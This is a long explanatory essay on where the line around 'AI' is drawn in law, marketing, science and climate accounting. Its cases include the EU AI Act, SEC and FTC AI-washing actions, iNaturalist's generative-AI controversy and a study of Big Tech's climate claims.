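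The chatbot counts as AI under every definition. The definitions differ on whether the weather model and the flood model do, and many people would be surprised to find those two in the same legal category as ChatGPT.

### Broad and narrow definitions

A broad definition is harder to evade. If a law on automated lending covered only neural networks, a bank could switch to decision trees and go on rejecting the same applicants. It also makes the label less important, because a company can't escape a functional definition by calling its product "statistical software". (False claims that a product uses AI are a separate problem, which regulators can treat as misleading advertising.)

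Broad definitions can also last longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Its definition of AI already listed content as an output, so it covered chatbots when they arrived. The Act's duties needed updating, however, and lawmakers had to add the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

The argument for narrow definitions is that they give people certainty and save them money. A small engineering firm with a regression-based flood model may have no significant duties under the AI Act, but it might have to pay a lawyer to find that out, and the lawyer would have to rely on guidelines that don't bind a court. A studio executive who reads the writers' contract can tell at once that ChatGPT is covered. The product names in the contract will become dated, but the negotiators also included a general description that can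 apply to later systems.

The better choice depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent. There is no reason for a rule about passing off synthetic text as human work to cover a flood model. But there is reason to include logistic regression in a rule about unfair lending, because an applicant wrongly refused a loan suffers the same loss as if the bank had used a neural network.

This makes the Commission's treatment of regression more troubling for loans than for floods. Lenders have used logistic regression to score applicants for decades. If the Commission means to exclude it, a bank could avoid the high-risk rules by choosing the older method. Some applicants might benefit, since a regression model is usually easier to explain and check. But they would lose the protections that lawmakers attached to credit decisions because of how those decisions affect people.

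## Where do companies, scientists and users draw the line?

Laws rarely specify what a company must call its product or what a scientist must call a model in a paper. People choose the word that suits their audience, and regulators usually intervene only when that word is false.

### False claims to use AI

US regulators call false claims to use AI "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees investment markets, settled with two investment advisers over such claims. According to the SEC (2024), Delphia, a Toronto firm, falsely claimed between 2019 and 2023 that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies were about to succeed. Delphia began collecting the data in 2019 but never applied AI to it, according to the trade publication PLANADVISER. The other adviser, Global Predictions, falsely advertised "AI-driven forecasts"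 and called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The firms agreed to pay $400,000 in total, without admitting or denying the findings.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has also brought cases over false claims about AI. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), a law firm's alert, counts thirteen such cases since 2024. The thirteenth, announced on 21 May 2026, concerned a marketing tool called "Active Listening". Cox Media Group's parent company and two other firms allegedly told customers that AI listened to people's conversations through their smart devices and used those conversations to target advertisements. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the FTC alleged that the technology didn't exist and that the firms were selling email lists acquired from data brokers. The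 firms proposed to settle for $930,000.

*FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims* (Gordon and Lawrence, 2026) connects the sales pitch to the common experience of seeing an advertisement for something one has just discussed with a friend. The buyers were businesses, as in seven of the FTC's last eight cases by DLA Piper's count. The word "AI" can apparently impress professional buyers as easily as it does the public.

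These cases don't help much in deciding what counts as AI, because none of them was borderline. If Delphia had fitted a simple regression to its clients' data and called the result AI, regulators would have had a harder case. The law firm Quinn Emanuel compares the SEC's AI cases with older ones in which companies sold technology that didn't work, or that secretly depended on manual work or other firms' equipment. On that view, the offence is lying about what a product does, which a regulator can prove without defining AI.

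Some cases against AI companies are about things other than the label "AI". In August 2026, for example, the SEC settled with the start-up GenesisAI over alleged misstatements about its projected revenue, valuation and customer demand (*GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026).

Beyond the harm to deceived customers, the FTC has justified its cases by arguing, in a statement quoted by DLA Piper, that businesses and consumers won't widely adopt AI unless they can trust the market. This assumes that one seller's false claims make buyers wary of honest sellers who use the same word.

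### When companies prefer a narrower label

Companies have less reason to advertise AI if customers dislike it, and Cicek's experiments suggest that some do. Examples of companies dropping the label are harder to find than examples of companies misusing it, because a company doesn't have to announce that it has dropped the label. But the dispute over AI in video games shows why a company might want a narrow definition of AI.

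Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, requires developers to disclose some uses of generative AI. It revised the requirement in January 2026, about two years after introducing it. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports that developers don't have to disclose AI-powered tools such as code helpers. They must disclose generated content that reaches players, including artwork, music, story text and translations, according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. PCGamesN reports that the rule also covers marketing materials and the game's store page.

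Valve draws the line according to what AI is used for. If a developer used the same large language model to write both code and a character's dialogue, they would have to disclose only the dialogue. This helps players who don't want to see generated art or read generated prose, but it is less useful to those who object to AI's energy use or its effect on jobs. A studio apparently wouldn't have to disclose that it used an image generator for early sketches instead of hiring an illustrator, as long as artists redrew everything for the finished game.

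Many people reacted angrily when the studio Crystal Dynamics' *Tomb Raider* remake carried an AI notice on Steam. The studio responded that the finished game's content would be "human-crafted". *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds*, a commentary on the episode, points out that if that is true, Valve's revised rules may not have required a notice. Other studios could reasonably conclude that they should disclose no more than Valve asks.

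### What scientists call their models

Scientists also use different words for the same work. On a page about its research, the Met Office describes a "National Capability AI Programme" and a "Data Science Framework", but it lists its aims in terms of "ML-based" (machine learning) and "physics-based" modelling. In an article for the public, it contrasts physics-based models with "AI-based" ones, such as FastNet, which it is developing with the Alan Turing Institute.

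"Machine learning" is more precise, since other scientists understand it to mean that a model learned from data. "AI" is more familiar to the public and to politicians, and it appears in the names of programmes that need money, such as AI4Climate, which a UK government department funds. The Met Office doesn't explain its choice of words, so this explanation is an inference from where each term appears.

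The public article also tries to reassure readers that AI "does not replace traditional science", although it describes using AI to replace specific components of physics-based models. Both statements can be true if "traditional science" means the whole body of knowledge and methods rather than every part of a program. But a reader who worries about AI taking over the forecast might miss the distinction.

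ECMWF's AIFS has "artificial intelligence" in its name, but its developers call it a "data-driven" forecasting system in their papers. That term avoids the associations of "AI" and emphasises the contrast with models based on equations of the atmosphere. It is also imperfect, because physics-based forecasts start from observations too.

Biologists who build species-recognition tools make similar choices. The UK's Biological Records Centre's *Image recognition in iRecord* calls its tool "image recognition" and a "classifier", and reports a test on more than 6.2 million images of almost 18,000 species. The California Academy of Sciences' 2019 press release *Global wildlife observation network iNaturalist surpasses 25 million observations* is about a platform with a similar tool, and it credits "artificial intelligence". Someone explaining a test to people who record wildlife has more need to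 be exact than a press officer seeking attention for a milestone.

A funder's name doesn't determine whether a project counts as AI. Climate Change AI gave $145,000 to a project that would map where little-studied species live. Climate Change AI's *Mitigating Climate Change Impacts on Biodiversity via Machine Learning Powered Assessment* describes the method as machine learning. One of the project's leaders was Scott Loarie, the executive director of iNaturalist, who was later involved in a much larger argument about what to call AI.

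### iNaturalist and its Google grant

iNaturalist is a nonprofit platform where people record wild plants, animals and fungi. More than 3.7 million people use it, and about 430,000 of them have helped to identify what others have found, according to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*. Someone uploads a photo of a beetle, for example, and a feature called "computer vision" suggests which species it might be. The user chooses a suggestion or a broader group, and other people confirm or correct it. Once they agree on the species, scientists can use the record.

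iNaturalist's computer vision model is a classifier, like the hail classifier but with many more possible answers. *New Computer Vision Model (v2.11) with 1,256 new taxa* (Loarie, 2024) announced a version from early 2024 that covered 84,878 species and other groups. One user who had uploaded pictures of a lawn weed for about six months replied with delight that the model now included it. Knowing Machines' *If Not Them, Us*, an essay on AI outside Silicon Valley, counts the model among the country's biggest AI success stories.

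On 10 June 2025 iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, to build a generative AI tool. Its computer vision could suggest a species' name, but it couldn't tell a beginner how to distinguish that species from a similar one. Experts often explained this in comments on other people's photos, where few beginners would find them. iNaturalist planned to turn these comments into short explanations and have a demonstration ready by the end of the year.

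Many users were furious and protested on the blog, on social media and in *What is this*, a thread on iNaturalist's forum. Some said they would delete their accounts. Much of the argument was about errors. One user noted that experts' remarks usually concern a single photo. If someone identifies a dragonfly from a marking, the same marking may not identify a younger insect or one from another region, but a language model could turn the remark into a rule for the whole species. Others worried that beginners would trust a confident explanation too much.

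They also objected to the energy and water that generative AI uses, and to the mining for its hardware, which can destroy habitats that iNaturalist's users care about. A defender of the project answered that people would probably use more resources doing the same work by hand, but gave no figures. Computer vision uses resources too. Knowing Machines reports that training the model takes several months and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

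Another objection concerned the volunteers whose knowledge the system would use. Some wanted credit and a chance to refuse. Others feared that automated explanations would seem more authoritative than taxonomists, who classify species, and would drive them away. Several people offered to write a shared guide themselves.

The project also had supporters, who pointed out that computer vision makes mistakes too. One suggested in *What is this* that the wording of the tips would matter. If a tip asked whether the scutellum, a small plate on an insect's back, is black or white, the observer would have to look at the insect, whereas a tip that gave the answer would encourage blind agreement.

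Loarie apologised for the poor communication. In iNaturalist's *What is this* thread, he wrote that Google would get nothing from the grant except the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and that iNaturalist only had to produce a demonstration. He promised not to fill the site with "AI generated slop". He also wrote that "Gen AI means so many things to different people" and that the demonstration would probably use a large language model in some way. iNaturalist added to its announcement that it would drop the tool if it proved unhelpful, harmed data quality or had outsized environmental effects. Some users were still dissatisfied because they couldn't tell exactly what iNaturalist intended to build.

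### What iNaturalist built

The demonstration appeared in December 2025, on a site separate from the main platform. iNaturalist (2025) started with about 1.27 million remarks and comments written by 28 experienced identifiers, who had agreed to take part, and four staff members. Staff removed very short ones and those on photos that nobody had identified to species level, which left 182,287. They then kept only species with at least 50 remarks or comments from at least three people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, wrote summaries for 150 of these species, with links to the original comments. iNaturalist also published estimates of the energy, carbon and water used.

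Experts disagreed about the results. In *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise*, the forum thread about the demonstration, a leading identifier of *Lucilia* flies found the summaries more coherent and helpful than the original comments. Others complained that readers had to click to see the comments, so many would read only the summary. Some again planned to delete their accounts, although the demonstration used only volunteers' comments.

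One user's test shows how a summary can mislead without inventing anything. The user learned from the demonstration that the ladybird *Hippodamia convergens* has two converging lines behind its head, and began identifying photos by them. The user recounts in *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise* that a discussion on one photo later revealed that at least one related species can have the same lines. The experts' comments had mainly compared the ladybird with a different group, *Coccinella*, so the summary was right about that comparison but inadequate for telling close relatives apart. *H. convergens* is over a hundred times more common on the site than the similar species, so the user had probably made few mistakes, if any, but a rare species would be easy to miss this way.

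By February 2026 iNaturalist had changed its plans. A staff member wrote in iNaturalist's *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction* that it would now build a way to search existing remarks "without summarizing or altering" them. The result, Identification Tips, was on the main site by June. People nominate useful remarks and vote on them, and each remark links to the photo it came from. A user asked whether AI chose which remarks to show. Staff answered in iNaturalist's *New search and sort tool for identifying* that it didn't, but that they might later explore using a predictive model to help sort them. The main complaint was that people can't nominate explanations written as separate comments. The site kept computer vision, and iNaturalist (2026) released a new model in July.

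### A technique, a funder or a word?

iNaturalist's supporters had called its computer vision "AI" for years, so the word alone can't explain the protest. Many protesters defended the computer vision feature. One called it "an amazing tool for science" but condemned the plan for generative AI as "anti-science".

Distrust of Google made matters worse. On Freethought Blogs, the biologist PZ Myers wrote that the grant would give the company another huge collection of human work to plunder, although iNaturalist had said that Google would get no special access to users' data. But iNaturalist had long depended on grants and credits from large technology companies, including Google. In 2024 it announced the release of a demonstration, made with money from Microsoft, that let people search 10 million photos by typing a description such as "a bird eating fruit". At least one opponent wrote that the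 new project would be just as wrong with a different funder and no carbon emissions.

That opponent objected mainly to the technique, writing that generative AI has no reasons and so can't explain why an observation belongs to a particular species, whereas a person can give reasons, cite sources and admit to being unsure. Under iNaturalist's plan, the language model would also summarise what experts look for, which may differ from the image patterns that computer vision responds to. Another user objected to the range of possible answers. Computer vision chooses from a fixed list of species and learns from many labelled photos of each, while a language model can write any sentence and would have few comments to work from for most species.

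Even these objections were partly about how AI would be used. The opponent who wanted the project scrapped could imagine a language model helping people search for experts' comments. Another user thought hardly anyone would mind a tool that pointed to useful comments, and that the problem was AI writing its own sentences. A supporter replied that a beginner who trusts a wrong species name is no better off than one who trusts a wrong explanation.

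For some people, though, the details of the project hardly mattered. An artist and animator in the thread accepted that arguments about energy and image scraping might not apply to it very well, but said people were angry that iNaturalist was adding generative AI at all, after image generators had copied artists' work and false information had spread online. This resembles spillover, but it isn't simply a mistake about what the tool does. Someone can know that a species guide is harmless and still refuse to support the technology behind it, just as they might boycott a company over one of its other products.

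A milder name than "generative AI" might have calmed people for a while. *Google bribes iNaturalist to use generative AI*, an online discussion, includes a second-hand account of a meeting with staff, according to which the term was just "badly worded corporate buzzspeak". One reader decided to wait before deleting anything, mainly because the account also said that Google would receive no data. But the demonstration six months later did use generative AI, both in its technique and in what it was used for, so anyone the account had reassured about the technology would have had reason to feel misled.

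The protesters were not a random sample of iNaturalist's users, and the forum can't show how many people held each view. The opening protest had 133 likes and Loarie's apology had 98, which doesn't suggest that the forum was entirely on one side. Identification Tips got a warmer welcome, but iNaturalist had removed both the generated text and the phrase "generative AI", so the reaction doesn't show whether users object to AI in general or to having it write for them. If iNaturalist later adds a predictive model to sort the remarks, the response should make this clearer.

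## How does the line change the count of benefits and harms?

Some iNaturalist users objected to generative AI's energy use while defending computer vision, which also uses energy. They judged the two technologies separately. Companies that defend AI's energy use often count all AI together, which can change the count of benefits and harms.

Suppose, using invented figures, that specialised models such as wind forecasts cause 1 unit of emissions and prevent 10, while chatbots cause 20 and prevent 2. Together they cause 21 units and prevent 12, a net increase of 9, but when they are counted separately, the specialised models reduce emissions by 9 units and the chatbots increase them by 18.

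Each side can choose the grouping that suits it. A critic of all AI can cite the combined loss, which hides the gain from the wind forecasts. A chatbot company would also prefer the combined figure, because a loss of 9 looks better than a loss of 18. If the specialised models saved 30 units instead of 10, the combined result would be a gain of 11. The company could then say that AI helps the climate, even though its chatbots would still lose 18.

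Someone deciding whether to keep the chatbots needs to know what would change without them. If the specialised models would carry on as before, closing the chatbots would improve the result by 18 units under either grouping. But some specialised models may depend on language models. Google's flash-flood forecasting model, for example, was trained on records that a large language model had extracted. Suppose that 3 of the 10 units saved by specialised models depended on language models. Shutting down the language models would then avoid 20 units of harm but lose 5 units of savings, those 3 plus the chatbots' own 2, so the result would improve by only 15.

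### A study of 154 climate claims

Ketan Joshi, an independent climate and energy analyst, argues in *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026) that technology companies use the vague word "AI" to make their chatbots look better for the climate than they are. Six organisations, most of them campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth US, commissioned the study (Jungblut, 2026, *AI That Helps the Climate Is Very Different From AI That Consumes*).

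Joshi searched the internet for prominent publications that present AI as a net benefit to the climate and chose eight. Two were chapters of a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The others were a paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, Google's 2025 environmental report, and four publications from Microsoft or one of its directors. In September and October 2025, Joshi identified 154 separate claims in these sources that AI reduces greenhouse gas emissions. He recorded the type of AI each claim was about and the strongest evidence cited for it.

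He classed 150 of the claims (97%) as being about "traditional" AI and four as being about consumer generative AI, such as ChatGPT. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft document. One was that GitHub Copilot helps developers write code up to 55% faster, which is at best an indirect way to cut emissions.

Joshi's "traditional" category covers predictive models, computer vision and robots, but also generative systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on the reports of the UN's climate panel. GenCast, a weather model that uses the same technique as many image generators, would belong there too. The study therefore separates large public tools from everything else, mainly by use and scale. It doesn't show that generative techniques do nothing for the climate.

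The category also includes 17 claims for which the type of AI was unclear. Joshi judged that none of them involved a consumer chatbot. Even if all 17 did, 133 claims, or 86%, would still be about traditional AI, so the main result doesn't depend on how Joshi classified them.

The result is good evidence of which examples these publications relied on. It is much weaker evidence about emissions, because Joshi counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions saved, and one successful system could cut more emissions than a hundred minor ones.

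### What the 74% measures

Joshi found that 26% of the claims cited published academic research, 29% corporate publications, and 8% other sources such as news media or unpublished papers, while 36% cited nothing. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), a press release from one of the groups behind the study, called 74% of the industry's claims "unproven". Jungblut went further and called them "unfounded".

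The 74% is the share of claims that didn't cite a published academic paper, while the other 26% did. Some of the 74% cited other kinds of evidence, and a claim without a citation can still be true. A citation doesn't prove a claim either, and Joshi's percentages describe only the type of source, not whether it supports what the publication said.

A WIRED headline, reproduced in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof*, also blurred the distinction between types of AI. It gave the impression that the claims were about generative AI, when Joshi's point was that almost none of them were.

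Google claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which based it on its experience with clients. The IEA supported a claim about fuel savings on cruise ships by citing a website that named no human authors.

Google exaggerated the benefit of its Solar API, which uses computer vision to map rooftops for solar panels, but the tool is probably still worthwhile. Google wrote that the tool would help its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times what it emitted by running the tool in 2024. Joshi found in the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes was the whole saving from the solar panels, not just the part due to the tool. Even if the tool was responsible for only 1% of the saving, that would be 60,000 tonnes, or 60 times the emissions from running it.

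Joshi acknowledges that he left out publications that appeared after he finished collecting claims, and that he didn't examine the mathematical models behind estimates of global savings. He also writes that the results "do not suggest AI technologies will have no climate benefits", and that some of the cited examples include measured reductions. His conclusion that the case for a net benefit is "utterly implausible" is too strong, because poor citations leave a benefit unproven but don't show that it is absent.

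Google told reporters that its estimates rested on scientific methods and transparent reporting, according to National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change*. Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond. Sasha Luccioni, who leads climate work at the AI company Hugging Face and had no part in the study, agreed that people often group very different technologies together. Gibson's *AI climate benefits struggle to compete with rising environmental footprint* (2026) reports that the consultancy GlobalData later drew the same distinction, finding measurable savings from predictive AI but little evidence of any from generative AI.

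### Sums that include all AI

Stern and colleagues, whose paper was among Joshi's sources, did count the electricity used by all AI, including chatbots. The Grantham Research Institute's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* gives their estimate that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2035 in power, transport and food. They concluded that these savings would be larger than the emissions from AI's electricity use.

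The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that emissions from all data centres will reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035. The low end of Stern's estimate of savings is about nine times that. If savings on this scale happen, they would exceed the emissions however the data centres' energy is divided between AI and other uses. The main disagreement over the combined total is therefore about whether the savings will happen.

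There are good reasons for doubt. The IEA's *AI and climate change* warns that nothing currently ensures wide adoption of the helpful applications, so their overall effect in 2035 could be marginal. People may also respond to greater efficiency by consuming more, for example by taking self-driving cars instead of trains. Sterman and Turliuk (2026) add that AI's emissions are growing now, while most of the savings would come later. The extra warming in between would last for decades or longer, even if the savings eventually cancelled out the emissions.

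A positive total also wouldn't show that chatbots do more good than harm. David Rolnick, a co-founder of Climate Change AI, wrote in a post quoted by Joshi that the systems with climate benefits mostly aren't the ones that use a lot of energy, and that "We can have the former without the latter". This is clearly true of an established wind forecast, but less true of newer tools that borrow from generative AI, such as the hail forecasting system that researchers built from a public image generator.

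### How much energy each kind of AI uses

To count the two kinds of AI separately, we would need to know how much energy each uses. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. About 465 TWh of the 2030 total would go to "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of chips designed for training and running AI.

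The term "AI-focused data centre" classifies buildings by their equipment, not by what people do with it. A company can train a weather model in an AI-focused data centre, and a bank can run a loan model on an ordinary server. The figure for AI-focused centres therefore doesn't measure generative AI specifically, and it leaves out AI that runs elsewhere.

Joshi relies instead on projections by Schneider Electric, which sells electrical equipment. In its scenarios for 2030, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI. But Joshi told Jungblut that he had found no reliable figures for traditional AI's energy use and assumed it was "not massive". In a later reply to an article by Al Gore, Joshi (2026) wrote that there aren't even good estimates of the emissions from all the world's data centres.

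The best-documented use of generative AI is surprisingly cheap. Google put the median text prompt to Gemini at 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, and OpenAI put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34. The IEA worked out what would happen if people sent 10 billion queries a day, roughly as many as all internet searches, and each used a generous 1 watt-hour:

10 billion queries × 1 watt-hour × 365 days ≈ 3.65 TWh a year

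That is less than 1% of what data centres used in 2025, so short written answers can't explain most of the planned growth. The IEA infers that companies want the capacity for other work, such as training large models, generating images and video, and running agents that carry out many steps on their own. Making a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a short text query. None of the companies that published a figure per query has said how it will divide its future capacity among these uses.

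Predictive models can also consume a lot of energy if enough people use them. Social networks and online shops run such models constantly to choose posts, products and advertisements for billions of people. Generative AI probably accounts for most of the growth in AI's energy use, but outsiders can't say how much. The term "generative AI" also covers both answering a text query, which takes little energy, and making a video, which takes much more.

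### Narrow models can do harm

Narrow prediction can also cause harm, as oil exploration shows, though Joshi's division could leave the impression that it is harmless and that generation is the problem. A company that estimates where oil lies from measurements of the rock is making a prediction, as a meteorologist does with hail, and a better prediction can lead to more oil production.

Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports on a peer-reviewed study that concluded AI's help to oil and gas production would outweigh its help to renewable energy. The researchers modelled 64 scenarios, and emissions fell only in those where AI did little to raise fossil fuel productivity. Public Citizen, a campaign group, gives the study's estimate of the net increase as 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2% to 4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions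 in 2024.

These results come from an economic model, so they depend on how much AI would really improve drilling. According to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*, two of the researchers, Will and Holly Alpine, are former Microsoft employees who founded a campaign against this use of AI. Even so, the study identifies a harm that Joshi's count of claims and a comparison between data centres and useful applications would both miss. A wind forecast and an oil forecast can use the same technique and amount of electricity but have opposite effects on emissions.

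Predictions about people can cause a different kind of harm. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they were incorrect or fraudulent. Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show them why a score was high.

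In the wider scandal, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, which pushed many families into debt. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. The country's data protection regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the model.

The model caused only part of this. Officials picked out some families by other means, and they applied the rules so harshly that a family could lose its entire allowance over a small mistake. But the model was a narrow predictive system that produced no text or pictures, and it probably used very little electricity. If energy were counted separately, the model would fall on the good side of the line.

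Predictions about fraud are also harder to check than predictions about hail, because officials find fraud and mistakes only where they look. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 applicants, and 50 people in each group have made a mistake. If officials check 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will find about 20 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. A model trained on these records that treats unchecked applications as correct will rate the first group as four times as risky. Officials who follow its scores will then check that group even more often, and the new records will appear to confirm the prediction.

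Difficulties like this are one reason the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who propose dividing the term "AI", are especially critical of predictions about people.

### General-purpose models and scientific results

General-purpose models are also useful for more than chat and entertainment. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

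Claude is a large language model that people also use to write emails. Its part in the proof was generative, since it produced new text, but mathematicians could check that text more strictly than anyone can check a weather forecast. Dividing AI into useful predictive tools and frivolous generative ones would wrongly count its contribution to a major mathematical result as frivolous.

The proof doesn't contradict Joshi, who was looking for reductions in emissions. Someone counting only emissions would count the electricity Claude used as a harm and record no benefit. So the result depends on which benefits people include as well as how they group the systems.

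Google's flood records, which Gemini extracted from news articles, are closer to Joshi's subject, since flood warnings help people adapt to climate change. Joshi listed 18 claims about adapting to climate change separately from the 154 about emissions, and none of them involved consumer generative AI. He finished collecting claims before Google published this work in 2026, so a new search might find more examples.

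General-purpose models also make costs harder to assign, because they have many uses, whereas a hail classifier has only one. Suppose that training a language model costs 100 units and that scientists account for 1% of its use. We could charge science 1 unit, in proportion to use. If the company would have trained the model for its other customers anyway, we could argue that science added nothing to the cost of training. If only scientists had wanted the model, they would have had to bear all 100 units. These methods measure different things, and the choice between them can determine whether the scientific work appears worth its cost.

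### Which line suits which comparison

Some questions can be answered without drawing a line. An engineer planning a power station has to know how much electricity a data centre will draw, regardless of whether its owner uses it for chatbots or storm forecasts. Calculating AI's total effect on the climate doesn't require a line either, provided that the total also includes harmful uses such as finding more oil.

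Drawing the line by technique is useful for comparing different ways to do the same job. If a charity wants to sort 100,000 reports by subject, it could use a large chatbot or a small model built for sorting text, and compare their cost and accuracy directly. The IEA notes that small specialised models increasingly match older general-purpose ones on narrow tasks while using far less energy.

If we want to know who benefits from AI and who suffers, we should draw the line by use. A line drawn by technique doesn't separate a wind forecast from an oil forecast, or a hail warning from a fraud accusation. The researchers who studied oil and gas draw the line by use. According to Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted*, they want governments to treat the emissions that AI enables in fossil fuel production as a separate policy category, and to restrict that use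 directly.

Someone deciding whether to build, fund or close a particular system has to look at that system alone. Averages for "AI" or even "predictive AI" won't help, since the latter group includes both Google's rooftop tool and the Dutch benefits model. The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet write that nobody can know in advance whether AI's long-run effect on energy use and the environment will be positive or negative. They recommend measuring conditions before and after people introduce a new system (summarised in Koomey 2026, *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*). For the rooftop tool, this would mean comparing similar neighbourhoods with and without it and counting the extra solar panels, which Google's figure of 6 million tonnes doesn't measure.

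## Should the single word be kept, divided or dropped?

Someone deciding whether to fund a flood model can ask about that model and ignore the word "AI". Journalists, pollsters and lawmakers often have to describe many systems at once, so they need to decide what to call the group. Some critics of the word "AI" want them to drop it, others want them to divide it into narrower terms, and its defenders think it is good enough.

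### Dropping the word

Bender argues that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and that attempts to define it soon run into problems. For example, if a program counts as AI because it does something that only people could do before, it is unclear whether one such task is enough or whether the program must do everything people can.

Bender also argues that the shared word makes some technologies seem more credible because of others. When people read fluent text, they imagine a mind behind it. Joseph Weizenbaum discovered this after writing the chatbot ELIZA in 1966. The program mostly turned users' statements into questions, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Today's chatbots create a stronger illusion, and Bender thinks salespeople use it to make unrelated products seem credible by calling them AI too.

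In the newsletter article *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025), Bender asks scientists to stop helping them. Her example is a University of Washington news story about a professor "using AI to improve hearing aids". A reader might conclude that AI keeps getting better at everything, and so find it more plausible that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team could use AI to rewrite the software behind US Social Security payments within months.

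This is a claim about favourable spillover, which researchers have hardly tested between such different systems. Cicek's experiments suggest that the word "AI" can also make shoppers less interested in a product. Bender's argument fits investors better. She cites a report that AI companies received 64% of the funding for US start-ups in the first half of 2025, though that figure doesn't show how much of the money the label attracted.

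The anthropologist Lucy Suchman is more concerned about AI's critics than its salespeople. People argue fiercely about AI, but hardly anyone disputes that it is a single thing. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, warns that critics who accept this premise help to reinforce it.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, apply a similar argument to protests. Posters at anti-AI demonstrations show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that treating all of these as one powerful agent supports AI companies' marketing, because a technology that could destroy civilisation must also be worth a lot of money. The single word also helps companies make promises. In 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI",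 although the most useful climate tools are mainly small predictive models.

Luccioni and LaCroix don't measure whether protests make AI companies more valuable. They mention that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction amid public opposition, so broad hostility to AI hasn't stopped protesters from getting results. But a data centre is a specific target, which fits their advice to be specific. Their claim that laws about "AI" will necessarily fail is too strong, because the EU's AI Act defines AI broadly but attaches most of its duties to particular uses.

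One organisation has actually given the word up. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school stopped using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Its director, Tucker (2022), in *Artifice and Intelligence*, wrote that "artificial intelligence" now works mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". The centre adopted four rules:

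- Explain as specifically as possible what the technology is and how it works.
- Point out what companies or governments keep secret about it.
- Name the companies that make and sell it.
- Describe people as acting, never the technology.

Under the last rule, "machine learning" might become "machine training", since training is something people do to a machine.

In one of Tucker's examples of the new style, 44 words replace the eight in "Employers are using AI to analyze workers' emotions." According to the replacement, companies advertise the software as able to label emotions from photographs and video, and nobody outside the companies knows how it works because they treat this as a trade secret.

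The longer version is much more informative but too long for a headline. It also invites doubt, since "software advertised as having the ability" implies that the software may not have it. That doubt may be justified, but a pollster who used this wording would push respondents towards an answer. Other replacements express a judgment more openly. Luccioni and LaCroix mention a proposal to say "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", which shortens to SALAMI.

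Even people who want to drop the word find it hard to do without a general term. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), which examines military systems, urges people to name the type of system they mean, but it begins by defining AI and uses abbreviations such as "AI-DSS", for AI-enabled decision support systems. *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, an essay for the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), repeats Suchman's warning but still counts about 329 papers on AI, because they had shaped what scholars were paying attention to.

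New terms can also develop the same problems as the ones they replace. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) suggests that researchers in the early 2000s may have said "software agents" because "artificial intelligence" had a bad reputation. Companies now use "agent" to sell AI, and Luccioni and LaCroix complain that the word obscures who is responsible for what a system does.

### Dividing it

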